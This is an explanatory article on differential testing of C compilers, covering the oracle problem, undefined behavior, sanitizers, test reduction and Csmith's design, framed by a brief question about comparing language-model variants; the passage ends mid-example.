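# Differential testing of compilers, and whether comparing variants can reveal safety regressions in language models

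## How can a test find a wrong answer when nobody knows the right one?

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two or more systems that should agree and investigates any disagreement. The method is best known for testing compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into instructions a processor can run. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs found this way in three years. Anyone with two versions of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can compare them using the same procedure. Developers compress such models, train them further and change their standing instructions, and each change produces a variant that ought to be as safe as the original. Whether comparing the two can reveal a loss of safety depends on how much of the reasoning behind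 compiler testing still holds for a system that can answer one question in many acceptable ways.

### Compilers and how they fail

A compiler translates source code in a language such as C into machine instructions that do what the source code prescribes. Researchers usually study two open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM (whose C compiler is called Clang). Many different sequences of instructions can do the same job, and some are much faster than others. For example, the C statement `y |= 255` sets the lowest eight bits of the integer `y` to 1. A literal translation reads the whole integer from memory, changes it and writes it back. An optimizing compiler for Intel-style processors can instead write a single byte of ones without reading anything.

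An optimization level sets how much of this rewriting the compiler attempts. According to GCC's *Optimization Levels*, the default, `-O0`, does almost no optimization and compiles fastest. `-O1` optimizes moderately and `-O2` fully. `-O3` also copies function bodies into the places that call them more aggressively and tries to process several elements of a loop at once. `-Os` optimizes for small program size.

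Every such rewrite must preserve the program's meaning, but some do not. Yang and colleagues describe an optimization as an analysis of the code, a safety check, and a transformation that runs only if the check succeeds. The most common root cause among the bugs they examined was a faulty safety check. In one LLVM bug, the check allowed a narrowing much like the single-byte trick above, even though another instruction had already modified the same memory. Turning the optimizer off does not avoid every bug, since they also found 4 in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared at `-O0`.

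Compiler bugs appear as crashes or miscompilations. In a crash, the compiler fails while translating, for example because one of its internal checks fails or it runs out of memory. People can recognize this as a fault without knowing what the program should have done. GCC's *Reporting Bugs* states that "Reliable compilers never crash". In a miscompilation, also called a wrong-code bug, the compiler finishes normally, often without a warning, but produces a program that does not do what the source code prescribes. That program may print a wrong number, stop early or run forever.

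Compilers can miscompile even simple code. Yang and colleagues give a five-line function that stores 1 in one variable and 255 in another and returns whether the first is greater than the second. It should return 0, but the version of GCC that shipped with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux compiled it to return 1.

Here a reader can work out the right answer in a moment. In a large program, a compiler bug shows up as a strange result somewhere, and programmers rarely suspect the compiler first. They have some reason not to. LLVM's developers write in their bug-reporting guide that many supposed LLVM bugs they chased down turned out to be bugs in the program being compiled.

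### The oracle problem

An ordinary test pairs an input with the output that the tester expects. The oracle is whatever decides whether the actual output is right, such as a written answer, a formal specification or a person who knows the subject. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behavior from incorrect behavior without an oracle. A crash is easy to recognize as a failure, but a miscompilation is not. Miscompilations are hardest to recognize when the test program is random, because nobody has written down the expected output and the program has no higher-level purpose from which to infer it. To predict the output, a person would have to work through hundreds of lines of meaningless arithmetic, following the same steps as the computer.

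One approach is to generate only programs whose results the generator can compute in advance. Yang and colleagues describe several attempts. Burgess and Saidi generated Fortran programs in which each assignment ran only once, which kept the results predictable, and found four bugs in two compilers. Lindig's generator built complicated data structures, filled them with known constants, passed them to a function and checked what arrived. It found 13 bugs. Such tests are convenient, but they leave out most of what real programs do; Lindig's, for example, had no control flow or arithmetic.

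Other kinds of programs have this problem too. In 1981 Davis and Weyuker started from the usual practice, in which a programmer runs a program on some test cases and considers it correct if those run correctly. This assumes that somebody can tell whether they did. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, credit Davis and Weyuker with pointing out that assumption and with the term "non-testable" for programs to which it is infeasible to apply an oracle, a way to judge the result. In a 1982 paper of her own, Weyuker dealt with programs that people write to discover something new, where anyone who already had the answer would not need the program. A random compiler test is a milder case. The rules of C may well determine what the program should print, but working it out by hand would take far too much work, and a tester wants to run millions of such programs.

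Davis and Weyuker discussed a remedy called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second program written independently to do the same job. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares the outputs. Patel and Hierons describe this procedure as N-version testing and note that the second program needs to share only some of the first one's functions, as long as the test stays within those shared functions. The oracle is only "pseudo" because nobody has shown that the second program's answer is right.

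### McKeeman's differential testing

Writing a second program just to check the first is expensive, but competing vendors had already each written a C compiler. William McKeeman and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation used such compilers to check one another, and *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) gave the method its name. A machine generates many test programs and feeds each one to several compilers. If the results differ, or if one compiler crashes or never finishes, the tester has found a possible bug. Very few tests will produce a difference in usable software, but a computer can run millions of them. McKeeman compared this to particle physicists sifting through masses of dull events for a few interesting ones.

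The first of the four practical issues he named was the quality of the tests. Feeding random characters to a C compiler produces an error message and tests little beyond the part that reads characters. His team therefore built test programs at seven levels, each satisfying more of the rules of C than the one before.

| Level | Test input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed because a line was too long for its buffer |
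| 2 | Valid words, separators and white space | One compiler failed on a number with too many leading zeros; another crashed on the constant `1E1000` |
| 3 | Grammatically correct C | One compiler rejected the legal expression `1==1==1`; few programs compiled |
| 4 | C with declared variables and correct types | Some programs compiled and ran, which gave the first interesting comparisons |
| 5 | C that meets all rules a compiler can check before running | Most programs compiled and ran, but many stopped on a division by zero |
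| 6 | C that also breaks no rule while running | A second run with added checks weeded out invalid tests |
| 7 | C modeled on a partly written program | Programs printed their variables at the end, so that differences became visible |

From level 2 upward, the programs came from a stochastic grammar, a set of rules for building pieces of C in which each rule has a probability. The generator starts with a symbol that stands for a whole program and keeps replacing symbols, choosing among the rules at random, until only C text remains. Level 6 also needed a check at run time, because whether a running program breaks one of C's rules can depend on values that aren't known until then. So after every mismatch, the system generated the same program again with a function call in place of each arithmetic operator. The function checked its operands, and the system discarded the test if the function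 found an error, such as a shift by more bits than the number has.

That check addressed the second issue, false alarms, which are mismatches not caused by a fault in any system under test. The C standard leaves the behavior of some constructs open, so two correct compilers may differ on them. For constructs with undefined behavior, the standard places no requirement on the result.

The third issue was that a generated program ran to 500 or 600 lines, nearly all of them irrelevant to the bug, and developers don't want to read that much code. McKeeman's system shortened each failing program automatically by trying 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1. It kept a change only if the failure still occurred. This often took 10,000 compilations or more and typically left a few lines.

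The fourth was that competing compilers may run on different machines. The system solved this by placing each test in a shared file store. A small program on every machine waited for a file to appear, ran the test and wrote back the result.

The system found new bugs every day it was used. Most were in the competitors' compilers, but a significant number were in Digital's own. One test with 10,000 nested parentheses brought down a shared server.

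McKeeman acknowledged that the developers disliked this kind of testing. A team that already has a backlog of customer complaints gains little from a tool that adds to it, and a random tester finds the same bug repeatedly until somebody fixes it. Developers typically responded to a machine-made test with "Nobody would do that." The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, on a visit, summed up one class of complaint: "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman accepted much of this criticism. He thought the method was best suited to software with few known errors left, and pointless where the developers could not or would not use the results.

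The evidence is weaker for the criticism that random programs find only bugs nobody would meet in practice. Yang and colleagues conservatively counted eight cases in which application developers had independently run into a wrong-code bug that Csmith, their random program generator, had already exposed. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs a priority high enough to block a release. Commercial vendors were less receptive, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the bad publicity and to the fact that the researchers were not paying customers.

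### What a mismatch proves

Let A(x) and B(x) be the outputs of two variants on an input x, and let R(x) be the set of outputs that the specification permits. A mismatch occurs when A(x) ≠ B(x). If R(x) has exactly one member, the two outputs cannot both be that member, so at least one is wrong. If R(x) has several members, both outputs may be right and the mismatch may be a false alarm. GCC's manual has a standard example, a function call that advances the same pointer twice among its arguments. Two compilers may handle this call differently and both be correct.

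All this assumes that each variant gives the same output every time. If it doesn't, the test is noisy, because two runs of the same variant can differ. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han studied the method at Google, where hundreds of teams use it to compare a modified version of a system with a trusted one. They listed noisy and flaky outcomes among its main limitations.

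Even when a disagreement between compilers comes from a real fault, it doesn't show which compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, a tester can go with the majority, but Yang and colleagues call this a heuristic because the minority may be right. With only two, the tester must trust one of them or examine the case by hand. A variant trusted in this way is called a reference, and a difference from it is not necessarily an error. McKeeman proposed comparing a new compiler with the one it would replace and flagging every changed result, correct or not, because customers may depend on the old behavior.

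Agreement proves much less, because when A(x) = B(x), the shared output may still lie outside R(x). The tester has learned only that this input showed no difference. The Ubuntu compiler returned the wrong answer for its five-line function at every optimization level, so comparing those levels would not have revealed the bug. Comparing it with the unpatched version of GCC, which did not have the bug, would have. More generally, variants that share source code can produce the same wrong output, as Li, Liu and Yu (2025) explain in *Solsmith*, a paper on a test generator for the smart-contract language Solidity.

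Barr and colleagues define terms for both weaknesses. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct answers, and complete if it accepts all of them. If a tester passes outputs that agree and fails outputs that differ, the oracle is unsound wherever the variants share an error and incomplete wherever the specification permits more than one answer.

How often either happens depends on what the tester compares. *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues, examined three options. The tester can compile one program with competing compilers and compare the outputs of the executables. The tester can also compile the program with a single compiler at several optimization levels and compare those outputs. Or the tester can alter the program in ways that must leave its output unchanged on certain inputs, then check that the compiled original and altered copies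 agree on those inputs.

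## When do two correct compilers give different answers?

Two correct compilers can give different answers when the C standard permits more than one result for a program. Random generators easily produce such programs, so anyone who compares compilers has to work hard to exclude them.

### What the C standard leaves open

Some behavior in C, such as the range of the type `int`, is implementation-defined, which means that each compiler must choose a meaning and document it. Other behavior, such as the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function call, is unspecified, which means that the compiler may choose among several alternatives and need not choose the same one each time. When behavior is undefined, the standard places no requirement on the result. A program has undefined behavior if it reads through a null pointer (an address that refers to no object) or adds two signed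 integers whose sum is too large for the type. *Finding Unstable Code via Compiler-Driven Differential Testing* (Li and Su, 2023) counts 211 circumstances of undefined behavior in the C17 edition of the standard.

According to *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012), a good test program never executes undefined behavior and never depends on a particular choice among unspecified alternatives. It may use implementation-defined behavior, because banning it would rule out even ordinary uses of `int`, but the tester then has to make sure that the compilers being compared have made the same choice.

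A bug in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, arose because the code depended on an unspecified order of evaluation. To print a message containing two addresses, tcpdump called the same formatting function twice within one list of arguments. The function stored its text in a single shared buffer, so whichever call ran later overwrote the result of the earlier one. Li and Su found that tcpdump compiled with Clang evaluated the arguments from first to last and printed the second address twice. Compiled with GCC, it evaluated them in the opposite order and printed the first address twice. The standard allows either order, so both compilers were correct even though each output was missing an address.

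Undefined behavior is an even bigger problem because once a program executes it, the set of permitted outputs, R(x), contains every possible output. No output can then be evidence of a compiler bug.

### An overflow check that disappears

Li and Su illustrate this with a function that outputs part of a buffer, starting at position `offset` and continuing for `len` bytes. In simplified form, its body is:

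```c
if (offset < 0 || len < 0 || offset + len > size)
    return -1;
if (offset + len < offset)   /* did the sum overflow? */
    return -1;
dump(data + offset, len);
return 0;
```

All the numbers are signed integers. The largest value of a 32-bit `int`, which C programs call `INT_MAX`, is 2,147,483,647. Suppose a caller passes `INT_MAX - 100` as the offset and 101 as the length. Their sum is one more than `INT_MAX`, and on ordinary processors it wraps around to the most negative `int`. The programmer added the second check to catch this case.

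| | Clang at `-O0` | Clang at `-O2` |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Passes, because the wrapped sum is negative and so not larger than `size` | Passes for the same reason |
| Second check | Detects that the sum is smaller than `offset` | Absent from the executable |
| Memory output | None | 101 bytes from far outside the buffer |
| Value returned | -1 | 0 |

Clang's removal of the second check is valid. The function returns earlier if `len` is negative, so `len` is at least zero when the check runs. The sum of `offset` and `len` can then be less than `offset` only if it overflows. Signed overflow is undefined, so the compiler may ignore every run in which it occurs. In all other runs the condition is false, so the branch is never taken.

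*A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2015) gives a general rule for when such a change is legal. A compiler may replace a program P with P′ if, for every input, either both programs produce the same result without undefined behavior, or P executes undefined behavior, in which case P′ may do anything. The call above falls under the second condition, so the executables from `-O0` and `-O2` are both correct translations, even though one of them leaks memory.

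Wang and colleagues use the term "unstable code" for code that a compiler may discard or rewrite under the C standard but not under a more forgiving dialect, such as one in which integer overflow always wraps around. Li and Su instead say that a program contains unstable code if two correct compilers produce executables whose outputs differ on some input.

Programmers have often blamed the compiler for removing checks. In 2008 US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, issued a security alert telling programmers to avoid newer versions of GCC. GCC's developers replied that the standard allowed the optimization and that many other compilers performed it too, and US-CERT later reworded the alert to refer to "some C compilers". Wang and colleagues tested 12 compilers on six checks and found that compilers commonly removed them. GCC had been deleting the check `x + 100 < x` since at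 least version 2.95.3, released in 2001. Some compilers removed checks even at `-O0`, so turning optimization off is not a reliable defense. The group's tool, STACK, reported unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages in the Debian Linux archive that contained C or C++.

For *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues examined 4,827 bug reports and Linux patches and identified 122 security bugs that correct compilers had introduced. In 60 of them, the compiler had removed security-related code. The researchers use "introduced" to mean only that the bug arises during compilation, without assigning responsibility. Compiler developers usually mark such reports as invalid. That is defensible under the standard, but a survey of 62 programmers by Xu and colleagues suggests that many C programmers do not know the assumption behind it.

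### Screening out invalid programs

A tester who wants to find compiler bugs has to discard these programs. McKeeman's system did so with run-time checks on arithmetic, and later testers have added other filters.

Compiler warnings are the easiest filter to apply. A tester can throw out any program that draws a warning about an uninitialized variable, but Regehr and colleagues point out that these warnings become unreliable once function calls, arrays or pointers are involved. *Don't Look UB* (Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason. Clang's optimizer can copy a function's body into the place that calls it, which exposes hidden faults. The part of Clang that issues warnings cannot do this, so the optimizer may act on undefined behavior that the programmer was not warned about.

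Sanitizers are compiler features that add checks to a program so that it reports certain faults as it runs. AddressSanitizer (ASan) looks for invalid memory accesses, such as reading past the end of an array or using memory after releasing it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) looks for various faults, including signed overflow and division by zero. MemorySanitizer (MSan) looks for uses of uninitialized memory. In the buffer example, UBSan would check each `offset + len` and report the overflow. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson report in *CSMITHEDGE* that programs typically take two to three times as long to run with sanitizers.

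The strictest filter is an interpreter such as tis-interpreter, which executes the program step by step and checks each operation against the standard. Frama-C is an analyzer that normally reasons about many possible executions at once, but it works like an interpreter on random compiler tests that take no input, because they have only one possible execution. Even-Mendoza and colleagues measured a typical slowdown of 28 times for Frama-C, so they ran it only after the sanitizers had found nothing.

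### What a clean sanitizer report leaves open

When a sanitizer reports a fault, the fault is nearly always real. A run with no reports is much weaker evidence that a program is free of undefined behavior, because sanitizers check for only some kinds of it. For instance, none of the three detects when a program compares the order of two pointers into different objects, although Li and Su found this mistake in Binutils, a widely used set of tools for handling executable files.

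Sanitizers also have bugs. Users notice false alarms but have little reason to notice a missing report. *UBfuzz* (Li and Su, 2024) presents a tool of the same name that looks for these missed reports by generating programs certain to contain a fault. The tool starts with a valid random program and runs it to record where its arrays lie in memory and what values its variables hold. It then inserts a statement that causes one chosen fault. For example, if a program reads a two-element array at index `k`, the tool can insert `k = 2` just before the read, so that the program reads past the end of the array.

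UBfuzz compiles the faulty program with a sanitizer under several compilers and optimization levels. If only some of the executables report the fault, the sanitizer may have failed in the others, or the optimizer may have legally deleted the faulty operation. To tell which, UBfuzz finds the source location where the sanitizer stopped one executable, then uses a debugger to check whether an executable with no report also runs code from that location. If it does, the operation is still there and the sanitizer probably missed it.

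In five months, UBfuzz produced 31 bug reports about the sanitizers in GCC and LLVM. Twenty-nine were about faults that a sanitizer missed, and two were about misleading error messages. Developers confirmed 20, fixed six and rejected one. In one confirmed case, GCC's ASan caught an overflow at `-O0` but missed it at `-O2` because the compiler had not inserted a check for that memory access.

Isemann and colleagues studied the other explanation, in which the optimizer removes the fault before the sanitizer can detect it. Their tool, LookUB, generates random programs and checks that if the unoptimized program produces a sanitizer report, the optimized one does too. It found 17 optimizations in Clang and 5 in GCC that break this rule.

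Most of the trouble in Clang arises because ASan and MSan add their checks after the main optimizations. The source code of one test program clears five bytes of a four-byte structure. LLVM shortens the operation to four bytes to match the structure's size. The executable no longer overflows, so ASan reports nothing, but the bug is still in the source code.

In a small login program with three memory bugs, sanitizers detected the bugs at `-O0` but reported none of them at `-O1` or `-O2`. At `-O2` the optimizer also removed the password check, so the program accepted any password.

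This is a reason to run sanitizers on unoptimized code, though doing so is not enough. Li and Su note that compilers make some simplifications even at `-O0`, and a few of the sanitizer bugs they found appear there. Combining sanitizers has mixed effects. Isemann and colleagues found that ASan caught more faults in Clang when UBSan was also on, because UBSan's checks interfered with optimization. But turning on UBSan alongside MSan could hide an uninitialized variable that MSan caught by itself.

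### How shrinking a test can spoil it

A valid program that exposes a bug can become invalid when the tester shortens it for the compiler's developers. The random programs that find bugs best are large, averaging 81 kilobytes in the experience of Regehr and colleagues. Finding the smallest version that still triggers the bug is impractical because it would mean trying every shorter program, so tools like McKeeman's cut down the large program instead.

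Zeller and Hildebrandt turned the idea into a general method, delta debugging, in 2000. Their algorithm removes a chunk of the input and repeats the test. If the failure persists, the algorithm keeps the shorter input; otherwise, it restores the chunk and tries another. When it can't remove any chunk of the current size without losing the failure, it tries smaller ones, and it stops when it can't remove even the smallest.

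Deleting text is a poor way to shrink C programs because removing a function's parameter, for example, also means changing every call to that function. John Regehr and colleagues built a reducer, C-Reduce, that makes these changes together. *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)*, an article on Regehr's blog, describes more than 100 kinds of transformation, which the tool applies repeatedly until the program stops shrinking. In the 2012 experiments, on 98 bug-triggering programs, C-Reduce's output was on average more than 25 times smaller than that of a standard line-based delta debugger.

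Both methods can go wrong in the same way. Regehr and colleagues give the example of a program that declares a variable `x`, sets it to 2 and returns `x + 1`. A correct compiler produces an executable that returns 3, and a buggy one produces something else. If the reducer deletes the line that sets `x`, the program reads an uninitialized variable. This is undefined behavior, so two correct compilers may well disagree about the result. GCC and Clang did disagree on a common Linux system, even with optimization off. The reducer checks only whether the outputs still differ, so it keeps the shorter program. It then continues to shrink an invalid program that may no longer trigger the original bug.

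A reducer for miscompilations therefore needs a stricter test at every step. C-Reduce lets the user supply this test as a script. A sound script checks that the shortened program has no undefined behavior and does not rely on unspecified choices. It also checks that both compilers accept the program, both executables finish in time, and their results differ. The reducer keeps a change only if every check passes.

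In *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, another post on his blog, Regehr reduced a test from GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, with and without checking for undefined behavior. An old version of LLVM had miscompiled the test. With tis-interpreter checking every step, the code shrank from 800 kilobytes to less than 4. Without a check, it shrank to 1 kilobyte, but the 1-kilobyte program misbehaved because it wrote outside an array. In his experience, a reduction that ignores undefined behavior is "roughly 100% likely" to end this way. Using ASan and UBSan instead of the interpreter did not solve the problem, because the reducer kept introducing faults that they do not cover. This tends to happen with any gap in the checks, since a reducer tries thousands of changes and keeps whatever passes.

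### The cost of caution

Testers can avoid much of this by generating only valid programs. Csmith, which Yang and colleagues used to find the bugs they reported, does so by restricting the code it generates and adding run-time guards to arithmetic. However, this makes its programs resemble one another. If a guard surrounds every multiplication, optimizations that apply only to unguarded multiplications go untested. For example, GCC can simplify `x * C == y * C` to `x == y` for a nonzero constant `C` if overflow is undefined, but Csmith's programs did not trigger that rule in the coverage experiments of Even-Mendoza and colleagues.

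Csmith has also found fewer bugs as developers have fixed the ones it can reach. In 2019 Regehr, who helped create it, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight and found no crash or miscompilation.

Even-Mendoza and colleagues modified Csmith to generate riskier programs, which are checked afterwards. Programs from the modified tool, CsmithEdge, may leave variables uninitialized, use null pointers or contain array indexes that could be out of bounds. For each program, the tool randomly selects which protections to relax and how often. Much of the risky code never runs, in which case the program is still valid. The team kept the riskiest settings low enough that a useful share of programs would pass the checks. One relaxation allows conflicting reads and writes of the same variable. None of the team's tools could detect the resulting faults, so they excluded programs with that relaxation from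 miscompilation testing.

CsmithEdge then removes unnecessary arithmetic guards. Each program takes no input, so it always runs the same way. One instrumented run therefore shows which guards prevented an undefined operation, and the tool can delete the others.

Checking every program with sanitizers and Frama-C would be slow, so the default version first compares the compilers and checks a program only if they disagree. With a 50-second limit on running time, the three approaches produced the following numbers of usable programs per hour.

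| Generator | Usable programs per hour |
|---|---|
| Csmith | 346 |
| CsmithEdge, checking every program | 105 |
| CsmithEdge, checking only after a mismatch | 215 |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because it includes programs with undetected undefined behavior on which the two compilers happened to agree. These programs cause no false alarms, but they do not test the compilers' correctness either.

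In six months CsmithEdge found seven previously unknown miscompilations: five in GCC, one in LLVM and one in Microsoft's compiler. It also found two cases in which GCC never finished compiling, both of which others had independently discovered. Csmith itself found no bugs in the same compilers. Six of the seven miscompilations appeared only after unnecessary guards were removed. In one of them, GCC executed an assignment that C's rules require the program to skip.

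The bug in Microsoft's compiler shows why risky code is useful in a test program even where it never runs. The program contained an array access far out of bounds, placed after a statement that always leaves the loop. The compiler moved the access ahead of that statement, and the program crashed. Csmith could not have found this bug, because it never generates an access that might be out of bounds.

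These results are good evidence that strict generation misses bugs, but they do not show that the relaxed generator is better in general. Csmith had been used on GCC and LLVM for about a decade, so most of the bugs it could find were already gone. Coverage of the compilers' own code rose only modestly. After 135,000 programs, CsmithEdge had exercised about 4,400 more lines of GCC and about 500 more lines of LLVM than Csmith had. The screening worked well, since only one of the many mismatches that the team examined by hand came from undefined behavior that the tools had missed.

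### Trusting the compilers and blaming the program

All these precautions guard against undefined behavior, whereas CompDiff, a method Li and Su published in 2023, looks for it. They assume that the compilers are correct and treat any mismatch as a sign of a fault in the program. CompDiff compiles one program with GCC and Clang, each at `-O0`, `-O1`, `-O2`, `-O3` and `-Os`, and runs all ten executables on the same input. The program must give the same output every time it runs, though a short script can remove variable parts, such as the current time, before the comparison.

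Li and Su first applied CompDiff to Juliet, a collection of small test programs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, each with a faulty and a corrected version. They selected 18,142 tests whose faults involve undefined behavior and compared CompDiff with ASan, UBSan and MSan combined.

| Kind of fault | Found by the sanitizers | Found by CompDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as buffer overflows | 94% | 63% |
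| Uninitialized memory | 7% | 92% |
| Integer overflow and related errors | 33% | 11% |
| Division by zero | 54% | 29% |
| Null pointer use | 92% | 93% |
| Size calculated from unrelated pointers | 0% | 100% |

CompDiff found 1,409 faults that the sanitizers missed and raised no false alarms on the corrected programs. Most of these faults came from uninitialized memory. To avoid false alarms, MSan reports an uninitialized value only when it affects which code runs next, so a program can print one without triggering a report. The printed value often depends on how the compiler arranged memory, and comparing outputs then reveals the fault.

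CompDiff's reliance on output also explains why it does worse on memory and integer errors. An overflow may corrupt memory that the program never prints. All ten executables may also give the same wrong answer, which is called a common-mode failure.

Juliet's programs are short and artificial, so Li and Su also tested 23 real projects, including Wireshark, OpenSSL and PHP. They combined CompDiff with AFL++, a tool that keeps altering inputs and favors those that reach new parts of a program. They reported 78 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 65 and fixed 52 by publication. The sanitizers missed 36 of the 78 in separate runs, but they also caught many bugs that CompDiff did not.

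CompDiff's assumption about compilers was mostly right. Only three of the 78 bugs were miscompilations, two in GCC and one in Clang. Four more came from differences in how compilers handle decimal arithmetic, and six from the fact that compilers may legitimately disagree about the line number of a statement that spans several lines. So when a program written by people produces a mismatch, the first place to look for the cause is the program itself. A mismatch suggests a compiler bug only when there is good reason to believe the program is valid, which the generators and filters are meant to provide.

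Running ten executables takes about ten times as much computation as running one, so Li and Su tested whether fewer would be enough. They took every subset of two or more configurations and counted how many of the Juliet faults each subset revealed. The best of the 45 pairs was GCC at `-O0` with Clang at `-O3`, which found about 98% of what all ten found with about a fifth of the computation. These two configurations differ in both compiler and optimization level. The worst pair was GCC at `-O2` with GCC at `-O3`, which share a code base and most of their optimizations.

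The 98% figure probably overstates how well small subsets detect bugs, because Juliet contains a limited range of faults. Clang at `-O0` paired with GCC at `-Os` found 69 of the 78 bugs from real projects, or 88%. As on Juliet, pairs of dissimilar configurations found the most bugs and pairs of similar ones the fewest.

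## How does Csmith write random programs that have only one correct output?

Csmith analyzes each test program while writing it and discards any new code that could have undefined behavior or whose effect could depend on an unspecified choice. Every correct compiler must therefore produce an executable with the same output.

It is easy to guarantee a single correct output for very simple programs, such as Lindig's, which had no arithmetic or control flow. Yang and colleagues also wanted programs that combine many features of C, because they expected those to expose more bugs. Csmith's programs contain loops, branches, function calls, `goto` statements, integer arithmetic, arrays, structs (records with several fields) and pointers to other pointers. Csmith is 40,000 lines long, and most of its complexity comes from keeping these programs valid.

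### Writing a program piece by piece

Csmith first generates some random struct types. It then builds a function from the top down. A function consists of statements, a statement may contain expressions, and an expression may contain smaller expressions. Csmith generates each piece in up to six steps.

1. Csmith picks a construct from those that its grammar allows at that point, using a table of probabilities. A filter rejects choices that make no sense there, such as a `continue` statement outside a loop, and choices that exceed a limit set by the user. After a rejection, Csmith picks again.
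2. If the construct needs a variable or function, Csmith picks an existing one or creates a new one.
3. If the construct leaves a type open, Csmith picks one. The operands of an addition must be integers, for example, but a parameter of a new function can have almost any type.
4. If the construct has parts, Csmith writes each part by the same procedure.
5. Csmith updates its record of what each pointer may point to.
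6. Csmith checks whether the new code is safe. If it is, Csmith commits the code to the program. If not, Csmith deletes the code and restores its records to their earlier state.

The team tuned about 80 probabilities by hand. Yang (2014), in *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers*, gives the default values for statements.

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Assignment | 40% or more |
| If-else | 15% |
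| For loop | 15% |
| Loop over the elements of arrays | Up to 10% |
| Return | 5% |
| Break, continue and goto | Up to 5% each |

When Csmith needs a variable, it creates a new one only 5% of the time. If most statements used new variables, few would depend on one another, so a compiler could discard much of the code without difficult analysis, and the test would expose fewer bugs. Yang based the probabilities on intuition and experience and does not claim they are the best possible.

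If an expression calls a function that does not exist yet, Csmith pauses the function it is writing, writes the new one, and then resumes the first. Every function that the first one calls is therefore complete by the time the first one is.

### One number to compare

Csmith finishes by adding a `main` function that calls the first function, then computes and prints a checksum of the program's global variables, which exist for the whole run. A checksum is a single number calculated from many values, so that a change in any of them will almost certainly change the number. Csmith leaves pointers out of the checksum because their values are memory addresses, and each compiler may arrange memory differently.

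The program has only one meaning, so the rules of C determine the final value of each of these variables, and therefore the checksum. In the notation used earlier, R(x) has exactly one member. Csmith cannot determine the checksum without running the program, but the tester does not need to know it, because if two executables print different checksums, at least one of them is wrong.

A wrong value does not affect the checksum if the program overwrites it before the end. Yang decided against adding checksums at intermediate points because the extra code could change how the compiler optimizes the program and so hide other bugs. Intermediate states can also differ legitimately when compilers evaluate expressions in different orders. Yang expected that, given enough random programs, a bug hidden in one would eventually show up in another.

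The checksum can still depend on implementation-defined behavior, such as the number of bits in an integer type. Yang and colleagues sort the common targets into roughly three groups by the sizes of `int` and `long`. Testers can compare compilers only within a group.

### Avoiding 243 kinds of trouble

The 1999 C standard, C99, describes 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior. Csmith avoids many of them by never writing the constructs that cause them. For the rest, it uses precautions while writing the program, checks that run inside the program, or both.

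| Problem | Precaution while writing | Check while running |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialized variable | Give every variable a value at once; let no `goto` skip that step | None |
| Infinite recursion | Let no function call itself, even indirectly | None |
| Signed overflow | Limit the range of loop counters | Arithmetic wrappers |
| Array index out of bounds | Limit the range of loop counters | Force the index into range |
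| Result depends on the order of evaluation | Effect analysis | None |
| Conflicting reads and writes of a variable | Effect analysis | None |
| Use of a pointer to a local variable that no longer exists | Pointer analysis | None |
| Use of a null pointer | Pointer analysis | Null checks |

An arithmetic wrapper is a small function that takes the place of an operator. The one for division looks roughly like this:

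```c
int safe_div(int a, int b)
{
    if (b == 0 || (a == INT_MIN && b == -1))
        return a;
    return a / b;
}
```

The second condition is needed because dividing `INT_MIN` (−2,147,483,648) by −1 gives a number one larger than `INT_MAX`. Returning `a` in these cases makes no mathematical sense, but the result is the same under every correct compiler. Such functions are easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues examined several existing libraries for safe arithmetic and found that the checks themselves executed undefined behavior.

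Csmith also keeps array indices within bounds. Some indices are loop counters that never go past the end of the array. For an index that could have any value, Csmith uses the remainder after dividing it by the array's length.

Pointers need more analysis because, although a program can test whether a pointer is null, C has no portable way to test whether the variable it points to still exists. A function's local variables disappear when it returns, but a global variable may still hold a pointer to one of them. Csmith allows this because forbidding it would rule out too many programs. For every pointer, it keeps a list of the objects that the pointer may refer to, with special entries for null and for a variable that no longer exists. It rejects code that would use a pointer while its list contains either special entry.

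Effect analysis deals with order of evaluation, the cause of the tcpdump bug described earlier. For every expression and function, Csmith records which variables it may read and which it may write. Suppose Csmith has written `p +` and proposes a call to `func()` as the second operand. If `func` may modify `p`, the sum depends on which operand the program evaluates first, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else. It cannot get stuck, because it always has some chance of picking a harmless constant.

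### When a later line makes an earlier one unsafe

Checking each piece as it is written is not enough when the program contains a loop. Yang and colleagues give this example:

```c
int i;
int *p = &i;
while (...) {
    *p = 3;
    ...
    p = 0;
}
```

The statement `*p = 3` stores 3 in whatever `p` points to. When Csmith writes this line, `p` can point only to `i`, so the line is safe. Csmith later adds `p = 0`, which makes the pointer null. That line is also safe on its own, but once Csmith closes the loop, the program can run it again, and on the second pass `*p = 3` writes through a null pointer.

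To catch this, Csmith first writes the body of the loop, checking each statement only against the code before it. When it closes the loop, it runs a full analysis, going over the loop repeatedly until the record of what the pointers may refer to stops changing. If any statement is unsafe, Csmith deletes statements from the end of the loop until the rest is safe. Here it has to delete only `p = 0`. This is about three times as fast as reanalyzing the whole program before adding each statement.

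The fault may take more than two passes to appear. In an example from Yang, `p1`, `p2` and `p3` initially point to `i`, `j` and `k`, and a loop contains four statements:

```c
p3 = p2;
*p3 = 0;
p2 = p1;
p1 = NULL;
```

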